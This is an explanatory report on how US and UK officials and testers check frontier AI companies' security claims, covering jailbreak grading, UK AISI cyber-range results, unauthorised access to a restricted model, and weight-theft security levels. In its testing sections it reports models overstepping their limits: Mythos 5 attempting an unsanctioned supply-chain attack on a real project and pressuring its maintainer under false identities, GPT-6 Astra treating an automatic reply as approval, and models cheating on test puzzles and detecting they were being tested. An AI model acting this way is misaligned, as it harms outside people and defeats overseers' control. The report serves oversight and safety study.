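# How governments question and check frontier AI companies' security claims after model releases

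## What a security claim is and who can check it

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an AI model it said it had "made safe for general use". Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, and Anthropic took the model offline for all users. According to Anthropic, the department believed there was a way around the model's protections.

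Fable 5 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies that build frontier models make security claims, which are statements about how dangerous a model is or how well it is guarded against misuse, protected from theft, or contained in testing. Officials in the United States and Britain have questioned such claims since at least 2024, usually after a release or an incident, when the model is already in use. The company holds nearly all the evidence, and how much of it an official can get depends on the kind of claim and on the official's legal powers.

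### Four kinds of claim

A claim about danger describes what a model could do for someone who had its full help. According to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic at first judged its Mythos class of models so disruptive that no existing safeguards were enough, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a public version. The company said that it had added protections, not that the danger had gone. A claim about protections needs different evidence from a claim about danger.

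To check how dangerous a model is, testers need time, expertise and access to the model with its protections off. They might have it find and exploit flaws in software, then compare the result with what skilled people manage without it. One success refutes a claim that the model cannot do something, but a failure proves less because better testers might have succeeded. Members of the public cannot run this test. According to Anthropic's launch post, queries to Fable 5 on some topics are answered by a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an outsider who probes those topics through the product is measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

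Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists training the model to behave safely, controls on access, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards, either for one behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or for a whole class of behaviours (a universal jailbreak). A typical safeguard claim from the Fable 5 launch, reported by SecurityWeek, was that outside researchers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of work in a bug bounty programme, which pays people for the flaws they find. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but it doesn't rule out narrow jailbreaks, and 1,000 hours is very little compared with the time the public will spend using a popular product.

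This is the kind of claim that outsiders can test best, since anyone with an account can try a jailbreak. Judging how serious a jailbreak is takes more work. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find them. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A critic therefore needs both a working jailbreak and a comparison with what other models and tools already offer. Anthropic has a stake in the results of this grading, and it calls its proposal an early draft and says the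 field has no agreed standard.

Claims about theft and access are even harder to test from outside. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model without the classifiers and monitoring that the company runs alongside it. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, for trusted users such as its cybersecurity partners, which protects people only if nobody else can gain access. An inspector could review the access lists and logs, or hire people to attempt a break-in. A proven theft would refute a claim that the weights are secure, but a theft may never be discovered, because the original weights stay in place and the product behaves as before.

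Containment means the technical limits that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. Engineers often test a model inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and a company may claim that the sandbox has no way out. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and the US congressman Greg Casar wrote to ask about them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient, objected that the company had not released the logs he had asked for, and said that the reply revealed "improper sandboxing". The logs and the sandbox's settings could confirm or refute a containment claim. Records kept by anyone whose systems the model reached can also refute it. Customers see none of this evidence, because the tests happen inside the company and often before there is a product.

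The first three kinds cover subjects on which companies already write policies. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies and tests frontier models, lists capability thresholds, model-weight security and measures against misuse among the common components of companies' safety policies. The public mostly sees the claims in a system card (Google says "model card"), the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. The developer decides which results to include. An outside reader can notice when a system card is missing or incomplete, but can rarely tell whether a printed result is right.

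### Who asks, who tests and who can compel

Seven kinds of public body appear in the disputes of 2024 to 2026, and they differ considerably in what they can force a company to do.

| Body | Its part | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body | Tests models by agreement with developers | Nothing on its own authority |
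| National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency | Brings expertise in hacking and classified knowledge | It is not a regulator of AI developers |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body | Tests models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| European AI Office, part of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Information, under powers in that Act |
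| Legislatures | Write letters, hold hearings, pass laws | US congressional committees can issue subpoenas; a letter from individual members binds nobody |
| Consumer-protection agencies, chiefly the US Federal Trade Commission | Ask whether a company deceived its customers | Documents and sworn answers |
| US state attorneys general | Enforce state consumer law and, in some states, new AI laws | Documents, and reports where state law requires them |

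Most bodies with the technical skill to test a model can do so only by invitation. Most of those that can compel an answer receive only documents from the company whose claim is in doubt. The European AI Office comes closest to having both the skill to test and the power to compel answers. The Commerce Department itself can also act through export controls, which require a government licence to send a technology abroad or give it to a foreign national. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in The Straits Times, the department based the Fable 5 order on a 2018 export-control law, using a power that an expert said it had never used before. The department can use that power to stop a company from sharing a model, but doing so does not by itself establish whether the model's safeguards work.

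### Promises and letters, 2024 to 2025

Before 2026 officials relied mainly on companies' promises. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. The text, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to assess risks before release, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not deploy a model if they cannot stay below that level. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. The text has no clause on containing a model during testing. It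 says companies should consider outside evaluators' findings "as appropriate", so each company decides when to do so. It calls the commitments voluntary, and it names no body to check them and no penalty for breaking them.

There was already reason to doubt that promises would be enough. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given UK AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

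The first prominent challenge to a particular release came from the US Senate. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 12 July the Washington Post reported, according to a later letter by Senator Charles Grassley, that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests to meet a launch date the company had set itself. Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii then put 12 questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US Senate letter of 22 July 2024, with answers due by 13 August. The senators never name GPT-4o and refer to the story only in a footnote. Their questions go well beyond one model. They asked how OpenAI keeps foreign adversaries from stealing a model, whether independent experts may test its systems before release, and whether it would give US agencies its next model to test. In one unusually sharp question, they asked for a number that a company confident in its safeguards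 ought to have, which is how large a pattern of misuse must grow before OpenAI's monitoring would be highly likely to catch it.

OpenAI answered on 31 July, ahead of the deadline. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, would not enforce most agreements that barred staff from criticising it, and had set up a safety and security committee, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman added on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, early access to its next model. This was a real but voluntary concession, and none of these assurances let senators check how the company had tested GPT-4o. The government had one legal tool at the time,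 President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the very largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials the companies' own results but no power to delay a release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. TIME pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its free users days earlier. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and a 17-page document with evaluations on 28 April. The document concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking, and it mentioned outside testers without naming them. In July, a member of the UK parliament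 asked the government for its assessment of whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister gave no assessment in the reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), but said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers.

On 29 August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers backed it. The list in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63. Only 14 of them sit in the House of Commons; the others are peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked it to treat any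 publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each release who had tested the model and when. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also disclosed that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release.

The signatories had a stronger case about the testers than about the delay. The Seoul text sets a deadline for each company's general safety framework, which was due by a summit in France in early 2025, but none for reports on individual models, so it is hard to call a late report a clear breach. Companies are also asked to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, and Google did not name UK AISI or any other tester until a journalist pressed it five months after the release. TIME noted a similar problem at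 xAI, which had still published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Peter Kyle, the minister then responsible for technology, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. When the letter appeared, the government's plans for AI legislation were behind schedule, and no British law required Google to name its testers or to give UK AISI a model before release.

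## How government testers checked claims about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

When British lawmakers wrote to Google in 2025, they thought it had told the public too little about its model. In April 2026 Anthropic faced the opposite suspicion, that it was saying too much. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Anthropic also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure "the world's most critical software".

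A warning like this is also good advertising, and some people took it that way. In *Mythos or mirage*, Rhidian Jowers (2026) of the security firm Airbus Protect told security architects to "look past the marketing", though his main worry was the burden that such a model puts on the people who run it. Epoch AI reports that other sceptics said more bluntly that Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

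Anthropic had given UK AISI early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in its account of the dispute that the institute had tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare it with earlier systems.

### A simulated break-in with 32 steps

UK AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model has to exploit a flaw to retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) said that such puzzles are also a poor stand-in for monitored networks.

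For this reason the institute also uses cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers, services and security flaws, in which testers run an attack and record how far it gets. The most important range in April, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database and steal data from it. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

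*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each run by the milestones it reaches, so a run that stops halfway still earns credit. UK AISI's posts give the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that finish all 32. The model works alone, with standard security-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

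Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

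In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It also reported that GPT-5.5 completed 3 runs in 10. The institute's first report on GPT-5.5 had given 2 in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Range | Complete runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
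|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5, May figure | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The last column shows how little ten runs can settle. It gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a small number of trials. If *p* is the share of successful runs, *n* the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

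(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 successes in 10, the interval is centred on about 36%, with a margin of about 25 points on either side. The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap from 31% to 60%, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two results are compatible. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in ten runs each, chance would split the nine at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

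The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Both results suggest a stronger model, but the samples are too small to tell how much stronger. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are also hard to rank. On the expert puzzles, UK AISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, down from the 73% it gave Mythos Preview in April. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the gap between the two models is within the margin of error. On The Last Ones, the margin of error covers only chance variation between runs on the same network. A hundred more runs would narrow it without showing how the model would do on a different network.

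### What the spring tests settled

Outside readers drew different conclusions from the April results. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took them as independent support for Anthropic's claims about the model's skill. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, thought it was still unclear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that the company described. Both readings are fair, because the test supports the claim that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models but gives much less support to the claim that it threatened well-protected organisations.

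AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The test range had no human defenders and none of the defensive software common in real companies, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 weakens any claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable, since GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because developers usually release their models with filters against hacking. Those filters may have worked, or few attackers may have tried.

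The spring results may also understate what the models could do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected further gains beyond it. A well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens. The institute's shorter tasks had also become too easy. According to AISI, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them every time with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task.

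### A network with defences

UK AISI then spent five months on a harder range called "Zero Energy", which it built with the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no route put there by the builders for the attacker to find. It also had stronger access controls, protected internal traffic and automated security software. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

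On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over the target part of the simulated network in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by an unrelated fault. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company had begun to release GPT-6 Astra in September after concluding that the model met the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its own safety policy.

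These samples are barely larger than the spring ones, but the results are one-sided enough to be informative. The lower bound of the Wilson interval is 76% for 12 successes in 12 and 74% for 11 in 11. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test conditions limit what the results show about real companies. UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the other caveats. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. It lacked the latest security updates, and the testers had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching for intruders. A router error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore measured what the models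 could do from inside the network and did not show whether they could have broken in from outside.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. September results from Irregular, a private testing firm, suggest some caution about evasion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 52% on evading detection, essentially unchanged from GPT-5.6 Sol, although average success on the firm's long attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

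Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC responded by advising organisations, as potential victims, to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, but this placed no new duty on OpenAI.

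### Tests with a live internet connection

These tests measured what a model can do when testers tell it to attack a simulated network. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered by accident that some models would go beyond the network they had been given. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had left the models connected to the live internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

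UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker adds harmful code to software that other people use. Mythos 5 tried to add such code to a public project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

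Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A Wilson interval around these figures would be misleading because it assumes the runs are independent. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. One agent also took most of the 19 actions during a single long effort.

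The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But some models misbehaved even with correct instructions. UK AISI stressed that no model had escaped from its sandbox, since the internet access was intentional. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models this access and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It made this containment mistake the same summer that officials were questioning companies about their own.

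The institute's general security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. UK AISI disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August. A second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI promised tighter control of internet access, as well as monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Its blog index lists an update on those changes, dated 1 October, and a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, dated 23 October.

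### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

In September the institute studied the same kind of behaviour safely by placing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with imitation websites and imitation software developers. The cyber classifiers were again off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

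Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48 each, with 14 and 3 completed attacks. The Wilson intervals would then be about 18–43% and 2–17%, which do not overlap, so the difference between these two models would be much better supported than the one between the two Mythos checkpoints.

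After UK AISI clarified in the task that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated outside target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

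These findings are in tension with OpenAI's own. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

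Both sets of results can be right, because a model can behave better on average but worse in a particular situation. OpenAI's figure is an overall count across tens of thousands of tasks, while UK AISI looked at one situation in which the model could make progress by breaking rules. OpenAI had already qualified its claim on 9 September, when it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, a caveat that UK AISI's result illustrates.

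UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its study. A model that detects signs of a test may follow the rules more carefully because those signs suggest it is being watched, or ignore the rules because they suggest nobody can get hurt. The institute concluded only that the behaviour it observed was possible outside a simulation.

### What testing by consent allows

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it works through agreements that both sides call voluntary, as in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These agreements can give the institute a working model with its classifiers off, which a demand for documents would not. When a model runs on the company's own computers, only the company can provide this access. Anthropic describes testing with classifiers off as standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations, but it leaves the safeguards themselves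 untested. To check those, testers must attack the protected version, as CAISI and the NSA did with Fable 5 in June.

Companies also influence how long the testers have. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that UK AISI tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours, so twelve runs fitted into four days only because several ran at once. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours. At that speed, a tester who finds a mistake in the set-up on the second day barely has time to repeat the work. A developer may also keep changing the model after the test, and the spring results suggest that a newer checkpoint can be noticeably stronger.

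Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than finding skilled labour. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 at the median price of $168 each. But somebody also has to design the network, check its settings and examine what the models did. The institute missed the router error in Zero Energy in its review, and faulty prompts had already affected the July runs.

Reading the records matters because a model may have succeeded by cheating. UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its hacking puzzles, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A score that counts such shortcuts overstates the skill the puzzle was meant to measure. Disguising a test is also difficult. In an experiment AISI published in April, a sandboxed AI agent identified both the institute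 and one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

AISI needs a developer's consent to test its leading closed models, so consent also determines which companies face a published comparison. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so readers can't use them to tell whether a competitor's model is safer or more dangerous. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in the future. It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

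## Who could reach the models: access lists and protection against theft

Anyone can download Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic let only chosen organisations use Mythos Preview. Anthropic was relying on the claim that the people with access to Mythos were few and trustworthy, and that nobody else could get in.

A company's claim about who can reach its model can fail in two ways. An outsider can get hold of a login and use the model until the company notices and shuts them out, or someone can copy the weights, in which case the company can't shut them out. The 2026 disputes over Mythos were about who could log in, while two US senators who wrote to the industry that spring were mainly worried about theft.

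### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were meant to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) says Anthropic consulted US security agencies when it added this larger group.

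Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who said that the NSA was also using Mythos in April, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off.

If a Bloomberg report of 21 April is right, the restriction failed on the first day. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's claim that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices, some of which hackers had learned from a breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

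Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, but neither confirmed nor denied the story. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that the access was real. The group still had access two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic had either not detected these users or not yet managed to remove them. None of these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights.

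David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but that is a guess. The episode is evidence of weak access controls, but it provides little evidence about who else got in. It also shows a limit of access lists, which record organisations, whereas the reported route into Mythos was through an individual at a contractor.

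### The organisations added in June

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the US government and others.

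Officials described more friction to the Washington Post. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, in The Asia Business Daily, relays their account that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, which the administration approved, and later told officials that it had granted access to about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name the additional organisations, and during that delay the administration began to consider export controls. Gizmodo quotes the Post as saying that these organisations "had already received access" when Anthropic disclosed them. If so, officials had no chance to object beforehand. The two groups total roughly the number that Anthropic announced publicly, so the announcement probably covered both, although none of these accounts says so.

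One of the 50 was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials told the Post that they suspected it of links to China, and the White House alleged "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party" in Axios' *"They screwed us"*. Neither account describes the evidence for these ties or alleges that the company misused Mythos.

The officials did not name the company. Herrera and Nolan write that other news accounts pointed to SK Telecom, which responded that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". SK Telecom's two main rivals also denied involvement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. KT said an internal review had found no such issues.

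Anthropic's account comes from unnamed sources close to the company. One told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic did so quickly. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls after learning of the telecommunications company's access, while a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had revoked the access without any such threat. The Anthropic sources answer the charge that the company was slow to act. They respond to the charge that officials got the names late only with a general assurance that Anthropic always worked closely with the government on access.

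The dates also don't quite match. The Asia Business Daily reports that SK Telecom joined Glasswing in early June, but Herrera and Nolan's source, speaking no later than 18 June, described a request made "several weeks ago". This fits SK Telecom only if "several weeks" means about two.

Anthropic lost some trust over the dispute, whichever company was involved. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Post, say the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The NSA's use of Mythos is consistent with wanting to keep it from foreigners, since an agency that found the model useful would have good reason to worry about who else had it.

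Anthropic never presented the short list as a lasting protection. In its June announcement, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such capabilities to defend themselves. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. As the programme admits more people, its safety depends more on how well Anthropic checks applicants and how quickly it notices intruders.

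### Nine questions about Chinese espionage

On 29 April, eight days after the Bloomberg report, Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to nine companies. These were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and two younger developers, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Banks' office published the standard text of the letters in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

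The senators cited an April 2025 report on how exposed frontier AI research is to Chinese spying, and the recent conviction of a former Google employee for stealing information about the company's AI development. They did not accuse any of the nine companies of losing its weights. Information about AI development need not include weights, and it may be harder to protect. A later RAND report points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, while its research know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

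Most of the nine questions are about insiders. The senators asked how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many people can reach the weights directly or indirectly, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and which jobs are closed to them. They also asked directly whether the company believes it can "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. In two more questions, they asked whether the company would notify the US government if it suspected a foreign-linked theft, or if one of its own models tried to send the weights out. A model acting on its own may have seemed a remote possibility in April. By August, after the summer's incidents, Banks was writing to the Treasury Secretary about models that companies had not yet released, as his office announced in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

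The question about how many people can reach the weights is a good one, because a spy could bribe, threaten or impersonate any of them. Counting Chinese nationals is a much cruder measure. The letter says that people with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure, but citizenship doesn't identify that group, and a spy service can also bribe Americans.

The senators' published letter asks the companies to respond to them in writing by 26 May, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gives the deadline as 20 May. The letter doesn't ask the companies to publish anything. One good reason to answer privately is that a public list of the roles with access to the weights could help someone trying to steal them decide whom to recruit. Axios mentions that leading AI firms had been giving Congress classified briefings. But outsiders can't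 compare the companies' private answers, and the senators' letter could not compel the companies to back up what they wrote. The closest substitute available to the public is what developers say in their safety policies.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a company can "robustly secure" its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. The usual scale for measuring this security comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They then assigned countermeasures to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with each level meant to stop one more class of attacker.

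| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Checks RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | External reviews and rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Continuous break-in tests, including by an elite outside team that sees the design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Deliberate attempts to extract the weights; compliance with a strict US government standard for cloud services |
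| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

A company at SL3 should therefore withstand a disgruntled employee but might not withstand an intelligence agency. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also says its lists are not a complete standard, so a company that claims to be "at SL3" is reporting its own judgement unless it says who checked and how.

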